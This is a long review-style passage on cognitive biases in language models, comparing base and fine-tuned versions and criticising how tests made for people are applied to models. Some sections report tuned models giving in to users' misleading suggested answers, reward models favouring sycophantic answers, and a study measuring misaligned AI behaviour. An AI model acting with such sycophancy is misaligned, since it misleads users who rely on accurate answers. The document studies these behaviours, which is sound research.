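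Both base models learned from human text, which is a bigger problem for the imitation account. If they had both copied the same human biases, those biases would make the models alike rather than separate them into groups. Cross-tuning detects differences between base models, which could come from their training text but also from their size, architecture or the way they learned to predict words. The clearest example is belief bias, which on valid arguments ran in the human direction in all six copies of T5 and was reversed in all six copies of OLMo.

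Neither base model showed this bias before fine-tuning, with scores of +0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. The researchers suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out, which would fit an earlier finding by some of them that instruction tuning can strengthen biases. But the base models may have been unable to do the test, and a model that answers almost at random will show almost no bias, whatever it learned in pretraining. Before tuning, OLMo scored 28.6% and T5 23.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing would give 25%.

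The choice of pretrained model also affects the results of preference tuning. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which are language models trained on people's preferences to score possible responses, so that another model can learn from the scores. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the pretrained models. As with OLMo and T5, two models trained on human text had different leanings after pretraining.

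### Two currencies of equal value

Yechiam and Tarabeih instead changed what models read immediately before a choice. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one but that "people tend to treat them differently". In the first study, people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas and 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas. These choices reveal a real preference because people gave up money to get Tenits. The researchers swapped the names in half the runs.

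The model then chose between a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, with equal chances, and a sure amount in one of the currencies. With a sure amount of 10, both options are worth the same. In 37.5% of runs, the model took the sure 10 when it was in the popular currency but not when it was in the other one. When the sure amount was only 5, half the value of the lottery, the model still copied people's taste in this way in 17% of runs.

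In the second study, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Anyone who simply wanted more money would make the same choices. The closest pair, 413 Tenits over 407 Tanas, shows only that people value a Tana at less than about 1.015 Tenits, so they might value the two equally or value a Tana slightly more. The models still favoured Tenits. The effect had a Cohen's *d* of 0.72, about as large as in the first study, for which the paper gives both 0.61 and 0.82. In every run, GPT-4o's explanation included the claim that people preferred the currency they had chosen.

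Yechiam and Tarabeih see this as copying without logic, but the wording of the prompt makes the mistake easy to make. The prompt contains a statement that people treat the currencies differently, followed by four examples that all end with people choosing Tenits. A reader would naturally assume that the examples illustrate the difference. Many people might make the same mistake, but the researchers didn't test any people.

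### Loss aversion that follows the prompt

In their third study, Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models about an invented experiment with the $6 coin flips, then offered them the same bets. In one version, half of the participants refused to risk more than $3, which implies a λ of about 2. In the other, most participants accepted a possible loss of $6 but not $7, which implies a λ of about 0.93. The researchers also varied the stated number of participants, from 43 to 10,583.

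In the fourth study, the models read the abstract of one of the three meta-analyses of loss aversion before they chose. The table shows the λ in each abstract and in the models' choices.

| Text in the prompt | λ in the text | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse people, large sample | About 2 | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Loss-averse people, small sample | About 2 | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| Gain-seeking people, large sample | About 0.93 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
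| Gain-seeking people, small sample | About 0.93 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Abstract by Brown and colleagues | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract by Yechiam and a colleague | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

GPT-4o accepted about twice as many bets after the abstract reporting a λ of 1.07 as after the one reporting 1.96, and the abstract reporting 1.31 gave results in between. With the full papers in the prompt, GPT-4o's own λ was 1.08 after the paper reporting 1.07 and 1.52 after the one reporting 1.96. The number of participants made almost no difference, although an experiment on 43 people is much weaker evidence of how people behave than a larger one.

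How much a model copied depended on the kind of text. Qwen followed the invented experiment closely but hardly reacted to the abstracts, while GPT-4o did the opposite. GPT-4o also copied less when it had to answer all the bets together instead of one at a time. The behaviour described in the prompt then affected its choices only where the possible loss equalled the possible gain, so copying did not lower its expected winnings.

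Yechiam and Tarabeih stress that the models copied loss aversion even when the text described it as a bias, so research on biases could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Similarly, Bini and colleagues found that models gave fewer rational answers after a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings. Yechiam and Tarabeih's result also counts against the idea that models reverse a bias because they have read that it is an error. But in their fourth study, they told the models to answer "using *only* the information provided below", which left a model that complied with little besides the reported λ to base its choice on. The condition without an abstract omitted this instruction, so the researchers can't tell how much of the change came from the abstract and how much from the instruction to rely on it.

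All four studies changed the prompt, not the training data. They show that two fine-tuned models copy behaviour from text in the prompt, which isn't the same as absorbing it in pretraining. An abstract in the prompt is the most relevant text the model has, whereas in pretraining the same abstract is a tiny part of a huge and often contradictory collection. Instruction tuning also teaches models to use what the prompt contains. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 without an abstract, even though the model had very probably seen the higher estimates in training. It acted on them only when one appeared in the prompt, which is evidence that the two kinds of copying differ.

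### Biases before fine-tuning

A more direct test is to give bias experiments to base models. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) did this for anchoring, using 100 factual questions with numerical answers. Each prompt began with an irrelevant number from a slot machine, and the model chose among nine answers. In the control version, a string of Xs replaced the number. The table shows how far the anchor moved the model's average answer, as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest options.

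| Model | Low anchor, base | Low anchor, tuned | High anchor, base | High anchor, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −11.2% | −14.1% | +13.4% | +20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.5% | −6.3% | +4.2% | +2.3% |

Both base models anchored in the human direction, and instruction tuning increased the effect in three of the four comparisons. For example, one question had a correct answer of 27 days and anchors of 15 and 49 days. Shifts of average size would move the base version of Qwen down by about four days after the low anchor and up by about five after the high one. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) also found mostly human-like anchoring in six small open models, including GPT-2, which dates from 2019, before instruction tuning was common. Its overall results exclude the most famous anchoring question in case the models had seen it in training.

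This is the best evidence that a classic bias can appear without fine-tuning, but it doesn't establish that the models learned it from people's judgments. The anchor was always one of the possible answers, so the models could have moved towards it merely because language models tend to repeat what is already in the text. Researchers could test this by leaving the anchor out of the options.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants to measure the probability that language models assigned to people's actual responses. Base models predicted these responses better than their fine-tuned versions did in almost every comparison. The average difference was small (*d* = 0.11 for instruction-tuned models), but experiments on reasoning showed some of the largest differences.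 Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn human heuristics and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

That interpretation fits the imitation account, but the measure covers every kind of response, not just biased ones. A model can do well on it by predicting which words people recognise or how often they press the wrong key. On risky choices, where many of the classic biases occur, the result is reversed. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared base models with fine-tuned models from the same developers. The base models predicted people's choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons on games with several rounds, such as bargaining. But on 1,001 choices between lotteries, the fine-tuned models predicted better in 62 of 90 comparisons.

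Base models may not choose between lotteries consistently enough to have a measurable λ. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) fitted a range of economic formulas to models' choices, including one that allows for loss aversion. The best formula predicted 93.9% of choices for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, but only 69.6% for its base version. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 82.7% and 74.9%. A λ estimated from choices that no formula fits well would mean little, so the size prediction is hardest to test in base models, where it matters most.

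Models might not need pretraining on human prose to be useful for predicting human choices. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024), researchers pretrained models on arithmetic and used their internal representations to predict how people choose between gambles. They fitted these predictions to data on human choices. The representations contained useful information about the gambles, but the models didn't show human biases by themselves.

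### Linking a bias to the training text

Social stereotypes are the one kind of bias researchers have traced to the text in detail. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 saved copies of models from different points in training. They compared the probabilities each copy gave to pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes developed mostly in the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterwards. The preference was stronger for stereotypes whose words occurred together unusually often in samples of the pretraining text. This correlation was absent at the start of training but present after 2,000 steps.

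Imitation should produce this pattern, but changing the text had mixed effects when Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Leaving out text from Reddit made the model's gender preferences more neutral on both tests, but moved its racial preferences in opposite directions on the two. Stereotypes are also easier to trace than cognitive biases, because they link particular words. To trace framing in the same way, researchers would have to find passages that describe similar facts positively or negatively and compare the judgments that follow.

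Researchers could settle the question more directly by adding text to the pretraining data and measuring the result. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, though for misaligned behaviour rather than cognitive biases. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and part of the effect survived later training.

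The same design would work for the disposition effect. Researchers could pretrain one copy of a model with extra stories about investors who keep losing shares, another with extra advice to sell such shares, and a third with neither. They would then test all three before and after fine-tuning. If imitation explains the reversal that Malberg and colleagues found, the copy trained on the advice should prefer to sell losing shares, and the copy trained on the stories should prefer to keep them.

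## Does fine-tuning create, remove or overcorrect biases?

In most published comparisons, the base model shows little bias and its fine-tuned version shows more, usually in the human direction. Fine-tuning may have added the bias, or it may have brought out one that the base model had learned but didn't display. Fine-tuning could also remove a human bias or, according to the overcorrection hypothesis, push a model so far from it that the bias reverses. No comparison so far has confirmed overcorrection.

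The table gives invented scores for each case, along with the further evidence that would support it.

| What fine-tuning did | Base model | Tuned model | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a human bias | 0.00 | +0.30 | The base model can do the test and has no internal trace of the bias |
| Brought out a human bias | 0.00 | +0.30 | The base model has an internal trace of the bias, or shows it after help with the format |
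| Removed a human bias | +0.30 | 0.00 | The tuned model still understands the test |
| Added a reversed bias | 0.00 | −0.30 | The base model can do the test |
| Overcorrected a human bias | +0.30 | −0.30 | The score falls through zero as training continues |

Fine-tuning produces the same scores whether it adds a bias or brings out one the model already had. A reversed bias in a tuned model is weak evidence of overcorrection unless the base model had the human bias.

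### Three biases before and after tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3 (also called DaVinci), T5 and Mistral 7B with tuned versions of the same models. Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct were only instruction-tuned. For GPT-3, the paper used OpenAI's DaVinci-002 as the instruction-tuned version and DaVinci-003 as the version that added reinforcement learning from human feedback.

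One of their tests measured the decoy effect, in which an option that nobody should want changes the choice between two others. A shopper may hesitate between a cheap phone and a better, more expensive one, then choose the better one when the shop adds a third phone that is worse than it and costs more. A decoy can also make the shopper more likely to choose the cheaper phone.

Another test measured the certainty effect, people's tendency to give extra weight to a guaranteed outcome. Many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but when both chances are quadrupled, they prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. The third test measured belief bias.

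Each score is the share of answers that were the target option in the treatment version, minus the corresponding share in the control version. For belief bias, the target is the logically correct answer.

| Model | Decoy, expensive target | Decoy, cheap target | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.04 |
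| DaVinci-002 | −0.13 | −0.08 | +0.24 | +0.19 | +0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.67 | +0.21 | +0.65 |
| T5 | +0.02 | −0.15 | +0.09 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18 | +0.20 | +0.17 | +0.50 | +0.39 |
| Mistral | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | +0.24 | −0.03 | +0.29 | +0.26 | +0.31 |

The certainty effect and belief bias rose in every family, although the rise in T5's certainty score could be due to chance. The largest change was a rise of 67 percentage points in the certainty effect from DaVinci to DaVinci-003. Forty-three of those points came between DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003, so preference tuning may have strengthened the bias. But OpenAI hasn't published exactly how these models differ.

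The decoy scores are not good evidence of a reversal, although they appear to cross zero in both directions. DaVinci almost always chose the last option. Itzhak and colleagues used every order of the options, so a model with this habit picks the target in half of the questions with two options and a third of those with three. That gives a score of 1/3 − 1/2 = −0.17, almost exactly what DaVinci scored. Random guessing gives the same figure, which could explain T5's −0.15. Flan-T5 scored −0.18 for a different reason. It chose the more expensive product nearly every time without a decoy, so adding a decoy couldn't make that choice much more common, and the model sometimes chose the even more expensive decoy instead.

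The base models' low scores on belief bias may also reflect weak logical ability. Among the three GPT models, those that were more accurate at logic had higher bias scores. Both belief scores use only arguments in which belief and logic favour the same answer. A model that reasons better about diamonds than about made-up objects such as "zint" would therefore get a positive score even if believability had no effect on its answers.

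The clearest sign that a bias existed before fine-tuning comes from Mistral. When the researchers added a few unrelated example choices to the prompt, such as one between a white and a black shirt, the base model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as Mistral-Instruct's score without examples. The bias seems to have appeared in the base model only once the examples made the format clear. However, the other base models' scores stayed low with similar examples.

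### An apparent reversal in OLMo

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* applied the same certainty and belief tests to OLMo before and after its developers' instruction tuning. The certainty score fell from zero to −0.13. Belief bias fell from +0.04 to −0.32 on valid arguments and rose from zero to +0.53 on invalid ones. The negative scores look like reversals that instruction tuning added, since the base model had almost no bias to overcorrect.

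The belief scores have a simpler explanation. Compared with arguments about invented objects, tuned OLMo accepted valid arguments with believable conclusions 32 percentage points less often, and rejected invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions 53 points more often. In both cases, it answered "invalid" more often when the argument was about real things. Suppose that real objects raise the share of "invalid" answers by r, and that belief shifts it by a further b in the human direction. Then:

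r − b = 0.32

r + b = 0.53

This gives r ≈ 0.43 and b ≈ 0.11. If valid and invalid arguments are affected in the same way, most of the apparent reversal comes from a tendency to answer "invalid", and the remaining effect of belief is in the human direction.

### Chatbot training and the preference for inaction

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases toward inaction and toward answering "no" that they had found in chatbots. According to Dolan, they compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: the base model, the version tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly, while the base model and Centaur showed neither.

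Including Centaur makes this comparison more informative than comparing only a base model and a chatbot. Centaur had learned to answer as participants in experiments do, so its lack of bias is harder to attribute to confusion about the task. Its results also show that fine-tuning doesn't always produce these biases, and that the training data matters. But they don't rule out a latent bias in the base model, because Centaur's training could have suppressed it.

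The experiment can't separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference tuning either, because Meta used both to make the chatbot version. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, blames alignment with what the company and its users considered good behaviour, and argues that asking people to rate responses is not enough to detect such biases. A rater who sees a cautious "no" to one version of a dilemma may find it sensible. To notice the inconsistency, the rater would also have to see the model's "no" to the opposite question, and raters don't normally see both answers together.

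### Replacing layers to remove the Knobe effect

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman starts a profitable programme, knowing that it will also harm the environment but not caring either way. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. If the programme helps the environment instead, most say he didn't help it intentionally, although his attitude is the same. This difference is called the Knobe effect.

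In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) gave models 80 scenarios of this kind, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones. Each model rated how intentional the side effect was from 0 to 10, and the researchers collected 283 ratings per scenario. The table shows the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones. In an earlier experiment, 22 people rated 20 of the scenarios, and the difference was 3.15.

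| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

Fine-tuning strengthened the effect in all six models, but only the two larger Gemma models exceeded the human figure. The Llama and Mistral models reached about half of it. As in the earlier comparisons, some base models may not have understood the task. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 5.59 for harmful side effects and 5.35 for helpful ones, about what one would expect if it picked numbers without regard to the scenario.

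The researchers then looked for the source of the effect inside the three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer receives a set of numbers, called activations, changes them and passes them on. Because the base and tuned versions of a model have the same structure, researchers can move activations from one to the other, a method called patching:

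1. They give the same scenario to both versions.
2. At a chosen layer, they replace the tuned model's activations with the base model's.
3. The tuned model's remaining layers process these activations and produce a rating.
4. They repeat this for every scenario and every layer, and calculate the Knobe effect for each layer.

Patching at the most effective layer reduced the effect from 1.60 to zero in Llama, from 1.67 to zero in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that a specific set of middle-to-late layers encodes the bias.

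That conclusion is stronger than the method supports. The base model's activations at layer 11 are the product of its first 11 layers, so patching them into the tuned model combines the base model's first 11 layers with the tuned model's later ones. The experiment shows that the effect depends on changes that fine-tuning made somewhere in those first 11 layers, but it doesn't isolate a single layer.

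The patch also undid other effects of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had raised Llama's MMLU score from 63.4% to 68.1%, and patching lowered it to 64.4%. In Mistral, fine-tuning had lowered the score from 59.5% to 53.4%, and patching raised it to 59.3%. Raimondi and colleagues describe the intervention as surgical because average performance across four tests fell only slightly, but that average combines gains and losses. Moving activations from the tuned model into the base model instead would test whether the changes in the lower layers are enough to produce the bias.

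### Traces of a bias in base models

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched base models for signs of biases that the models don't display. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, including a user's suggested answer, distracting facts, badly chosen examples and an invented earlier answer from the assistant. The table shows how many times each model switched from a correct answer to the one the cue suggested.

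| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | About 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | About 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | About 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | About 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | About 3,680 |

The researchers gave the base models the same prompts and tested whether their activations distinguished the questions on which the tuned model gave in to the cue from those on which it resisted. Because some questions are harder than others, they repeated the test without the cues. For suggested answers, the average AUROC in the four families other than Qwen was 0.70 with the cue and 0.54 without it. For the other kinds of cue, it was 0.54 and 0.52. In the tuned models, the scores with the cue were 0.83 for suggested answers and 0.73 for the others.

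Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened an existing response to suggested answers and created most of the sensitivity to the other cues. The traces also affect tuned models' answers, at least slightly. Subtracting the pattern associated with giving in from the tuned models' activations corrected 7% to 20% of the wrong answers, compared with under 5% for a random pattern. Huang and colleagues reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32% with a similar method on a wider range of biases, but they tested only tuned models, so their experiment can't show when the biases arose.

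Qwen is an exception, since its base model gave in more often than its tuned version. Its developers had used earlier chatbots to filter some of its pretraining data and write some of the rest. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may explain the base model's behaviour. If so, even a base model may show effects of another model's fine-tuning, and comparing base and tuned versions won't cleanly separate the effects of human text from those of later training.

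### Instruction tuning or preference tuning?

To separate the effects of the fine-tuning stages, researchers need copies of a model saved after each one. The developers of OLMo 3 released copies saved after instruction tuning, after preference tuning, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used these copies to trace when a preference for harmless options emerged. In the 32-billion-parameter chat model, the preference stayed flat during instruction tuning and rose sharply during preference tuning. A reasoning version of OLMo went through the same types of training without acquiring it. The chat model's preference data ranked responses in conversations, whereas the reasoning model's data contrasted the work of stronger and weaker reasoners. The kind of response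 favored in the data evidently mattered more than the use of preference tuning itself.

This is strong evidence that preference tuning can create a tendency, though a preference for harmless options isn't a cognitive bias and may be what the developers wanted. Preference tuning is therefore a plausible source of the reluctance to act that Cheung and colleagues found. Testing their dilemmas on the same copies of OLMo would show whether the two tendencies appear together.

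Other tendencies change differently across training stages. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that the overall proportion of bias in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, by the paper's own measure, rose from 35.8% after instruction tuning to 46.2% after preference tuning and 51.5% after the final stage. This proportion doesn't show the direction of a bias, so it can't show whether one reversed. By contrast, Yahia and colleagues found almost no change in the smallest OLMo 2 model's preference for stereotyped sentences, which was 59.1% after instruction tuning, 59.9% after preference tuning and 59.4% late in the final stage.

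### Has any bias been overcorrected?

The overcorrection hypothesis predicts that a base model starts with a human bias, that training weakens it, and that more of the same training reverses it. The reward models used in preference tuning could cause this. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that these models favour long, vague, jargon-filled or sycophantic answers more than people do. If raters slightly prefer answers that resist a familiar bias, a reward model could exaggerate that preference too, and training the language model on its scores could then reverse the bias. This mechanism remains only a possibility, because the paper studied features of style and content rather than cognitive biases.

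Loss aversion is one suggestive case. Kraishan found negative loss-aversion scores in all seven of his models and proposed that training for rational answers had taught them to maximise expected value. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) provide some support for this in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. They gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. The choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which Kraishan also tested, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal maximiser of expected payoff, compared with 0.14 for people's choices.

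Maximising expected value removes loss aversion rather than reversing it, so it is not overcorrection, even though it can score −1 on Kraishan's test. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models barely responded to whether the wording described gains or losses, which again looks like a bias being removed. Their evidence comes from variations on only three pairs of gambles.

They trace the difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. For example, the mathematical version of Qwen2.5 7B behaved much more like the ideal maximiser than the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Other stages of training seemed to have little effect. If that is right, preference tuning is not the main reason loss aversion disappears.

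GPT-4o's deference to critics is the other suggestive case. People usually give advice too little weight, but GPT-4o gave opposing advice too much. Human raters may reward models for agreeing. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, most base models almost never adopted a misleading suggestion, whereas their tuned versions often did. Tuning could have turned stubbornness into excessive deference. But the base models may have ignored the suggestions because they didn't treat them as evidence, rather than because they overvalued their own opinions.

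Another of their results is evidence against overcorrection. Tuned OLMo 2 stuck with a planted wrong answer that appeared to be its own about 99% of the time, on questions it could otherwise answer correctly. If fine-tuning had corrected stubbornness, it should also have made models less attached to such answers. In tuned Llama, the internal patterns for following the user and for sticking to an earlier answer pointed in partly opposite directions. Fine-tuning seems to have produced both tendencies, much like the two effects that Kumaran and colleagues found, rather than moving models along a single scale from stubborn to deferential.

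Fine-tuned models move away from human behaviour more generally. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, a news article on the study by Binz and colleagues, reports that base models predicted people's answers better than tuned models did, and that the gap was largest for reasoning models and grew with each generation of Qwen. This doesn't favour overcorrection over removal, because losing a human bias and reversing it both make a model worse at predicting people.

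None of these experiments shows a human-like bias reversing during preference tuning. The ones that follow a model through that stage don't measure the classic biases with signed scores, which would show a bias's direction. Experiments that do use signed scores mostly compare a base model with a finished one. Many base models also score close to zero, so they have almost no human-like bias to overcorrect.

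### Watching a bias cross zero

Researchers could test this directly by giving each saved copy of OLMo 3, and a group of people, the same large set of paired items for framing, the disposition effect and status quo bias. They would put a few unrelated examples in the prompt to show the base model the format, and check separately that it could compare the quantities in each question. Overcorrection would require a reliably positive score in an early copy and a reliably negative one in a later copy. If the score fell to zero and stayed there, training would have removed the bias.

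To establish the cause, the researchers would then continue training the copy saved after instruction tuning. One group of models would receive the usual preference data, another would receive the same data without comparisons that reward resisting the bias, and a third would receive extra comparisons of that kind. If overcorrection is real, the bias should reverse most strongly in the third group and least in the second, and longer training should make the reversal larger. Each group would need many models trained with different random seeds, because *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* found that changing the seed alone could change the sign of OLMo's status quo bias.

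## How far do tests made for people measure the same thing in models?

Researchers who say that a model has a stronger bias than people, or that fine-tuning reversed a bias, assume that the test measures the same thing in each case. This is an assumption about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its name suggests. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2025) treats validity as a property of how scores are interpreted, not of the test itself. Evidence that a questionnaire measures anxiety in people therefore doesn't show that it measures anxiety in a model, even if the model's answers are consistent. Lin compares such consistency to that of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same maximum reading every time although the water is much hotter.

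Comparing two groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that the test works the same way in both. Psychologists often describe the answer to question i as

x<sub>i</sub> = τ<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>ξ + ε<sub>i</sub>

Here ξ is the level of the trait, λ<sub>i</sub> is how strongly the answer depends on it, τ<sub>i</sub> is the expected answer when ξ is zero, and ε<sub>i</sub> is random error. If a model has the same ξ as a person but tends to give higher numbers, raising τ<sub>i</sub> by one point on every question, its average score will be one point higher even though the trait is the same. *Position* (2025) argues that nobody can treat a model's score as equivalent to a person's without first testing for invariance.

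### A habit that looks like a personality

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-question personality test that 20,993 people had taken. Some of its questions are worded in opposite directions. People who agree with "I worry about things" usually disagree with "I keep my cool", so their average answers to the two kinds of question are negatively correlated. A model that favours high numbers whatever the question agrees with both. If models differ mainly in such habits, the correlation across models is positive.

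If the correlation is ρ, habits of this kind account for (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between respondents. On neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so these habits accounted for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Across all five traits in the test, the share was 9% to 16% in people and 81% to 90% in models.

These figures would also be high if the test worked but every model had the same personality. The models should then share a recognisable profile, such as high agreeableness, but they clustered near the middle of the scale on every trait. Five chose the same number for all 300 questions. The ten commercial models had weaker habits than the open ones, but still stronger than the average person's. The problem was worse in tests of risk-taking, including choices between lotteries, than in the personality test.

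*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes similar failures, in which models' answers group by question direction rather than by trait. It adds that the test may be at fault, so a failure doesn't prove that models lack the trait.

### Why paired experiments are on firmer ground

Most bias tests avoid this particular problem because they compare a model with itself. If a habit adds b to every answer, subtracting the control answer from the treatment answer removes it:

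(treatment + b) − (control + b) = treatment − control

The best argument for using human bias tests on models is that the tests compare answers to versions of a question that differ only in an irrelevant feature. If the answers differ, we can conclude that the feature moved them without any theory of how the respondent thinks, whether it is a person, a model or a spreadsheet. A habit of favoring a particular word or label cancels out in the comparison unless the change also alters what that word or label stands for, which is why some tests need crossed question forms.

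Tests made for people are better evidence that a model reverses a human bias than that it exaggerates one. Either claim requires higher answers to mean the same thing for people and models, but a claim of exaggeration also requires each step on the scale to be equally large for both, which is much harder to establish.

The feature that a test varies must also be irrelevant given what the model infers from the prompt. Lin describes an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which a model simulated shoppers. When they raised a product's price from $5 to $8, the model inferred that competitors' prices and past prices had changed too. As a result, simulated purchases at first rose with the price. The demand curve became plausible when the prompt explained how the experiment varied the price.

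*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) applied this idea to status quo bias. Five recent models, one run at two levels of reasoning effort, judged which of two options was better for a person in each of 32 everyday decisions. The prompt stated that the "status quo" label had been assigned at random and that switching was free. Jhang confirmed no effect of the label in either direction. By contrast, advice from someone who had reviewed the person's circumstances moved the judgments by more than five percentage points in every configuration.

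This gives more reason to suspect that hints in the scenarios caused the preference for change that Malberg and colleagues found. However, Jhang also used newer models and asked for probabilities instead of choices.

### Famous questions and new ones

Many bias tests are famous, so models' training data probably includes the questions, the correct answers and the usual human mistakes. Imperatrice and colleagues tested for this in their study of the decision model Jev. They collected 41,500 responses between 30 September and 5 October 2026. They used both original and edited versions of most problems, and presented the answers in both orders when Jev chose from a list.

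The clearest difference came from a problem like the one about Linda the bank teller. Jev had to decide whether someone was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. It chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original problem and incorrectly in all 500 responses to the edited one. It reported an average confidence of about 95% in the wrong answers.

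Memorisation may be only part of the explanation, because Jev also solved three adapted versions of classic trick questions every time. In 30 further scenarios about combined events, it was always right in eleven, always wrong in nine, and inconsistent in the other ten. It can therefore apply the rule to some unfamiliar problems. The scenarios differed in plausibility, grammar and language, any of which could have affected its answers.

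A model that has seen a test before may remember the right answer and so appear to lack the bias. This is less of a problem for claims that a bias is reversed, because remembering the answer wouldn't normally produce the opposite mistake.

If a test measures the same ability in people and models, the order of difficulty of its questions should be similar for both. *Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, which tested models up to GPT-4 on rewritten versions of classic problems, reports that the questions people found hardest weren't always the hardest for models.

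### Fifteen thousand answers to thirty questions

Jev was wrong in 54% of its 15,000 responses to those 30 scenarios. Its responses to each scenario were mostly alike, so the margin of error should be based on the number of scenarios, not responses. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a margin of at least 16 percentage points, compared with about 0.8 if every response were independent.

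With k questions and n answers to each, the variance of the average is

V<sub>q</sub>/k + V<sub>r</sub>/(kn)

where V<sub>q</sub> is the variance between questions and V<sub>r</sub> is the variance between repeated answers to the same question. More answers reduce only the second term. Lin warns that treating 1,000 responses from one model as 1,000 participants makes results look far more certain than they are. Imperatrice and colleagues avoid this mistake by stating that their repeated calls describe only the prompts they used.

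Researchers can also account for the grouping in their statistical analysis. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tests whether repeating a statement changes how models rate it. Its analysis gives each statement its own baseline, because some statements get higher ratings whether or not the model has seen them before. Even then, asking one model many questions gives evidence about that model only. Meyer and colleagues counted each of their 56 models as a single respondent, which is the right unit for conclusions about models in general.

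A large experiment can also detect effects that are too small to matter. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev what opening price to offer a car buyer, using 125 names associated with different ethnic groups and genders. When the prompt stated the buyer's ethnicity, the average price was $12.30 lower for Black customers than for white ones, and the confidence interval excluded zero. A classic study of car dealers found discrimination in the opposite direction, but the difference here was only 0.6% of the range of prices on offer.

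### Results that change with the order of the answers

People often prefer to eliminate one risk completely, even when another option would prevent more harm. In an edited test of this zero-risk bias, with two programmes that cost the same, Jev chose the one that prevented more harm in 99.6% of responses when that programme came second, but in only 65.6% when it came first. An experiment that used only one order would have shown either almost no bias or a considerable one, depending on the order.

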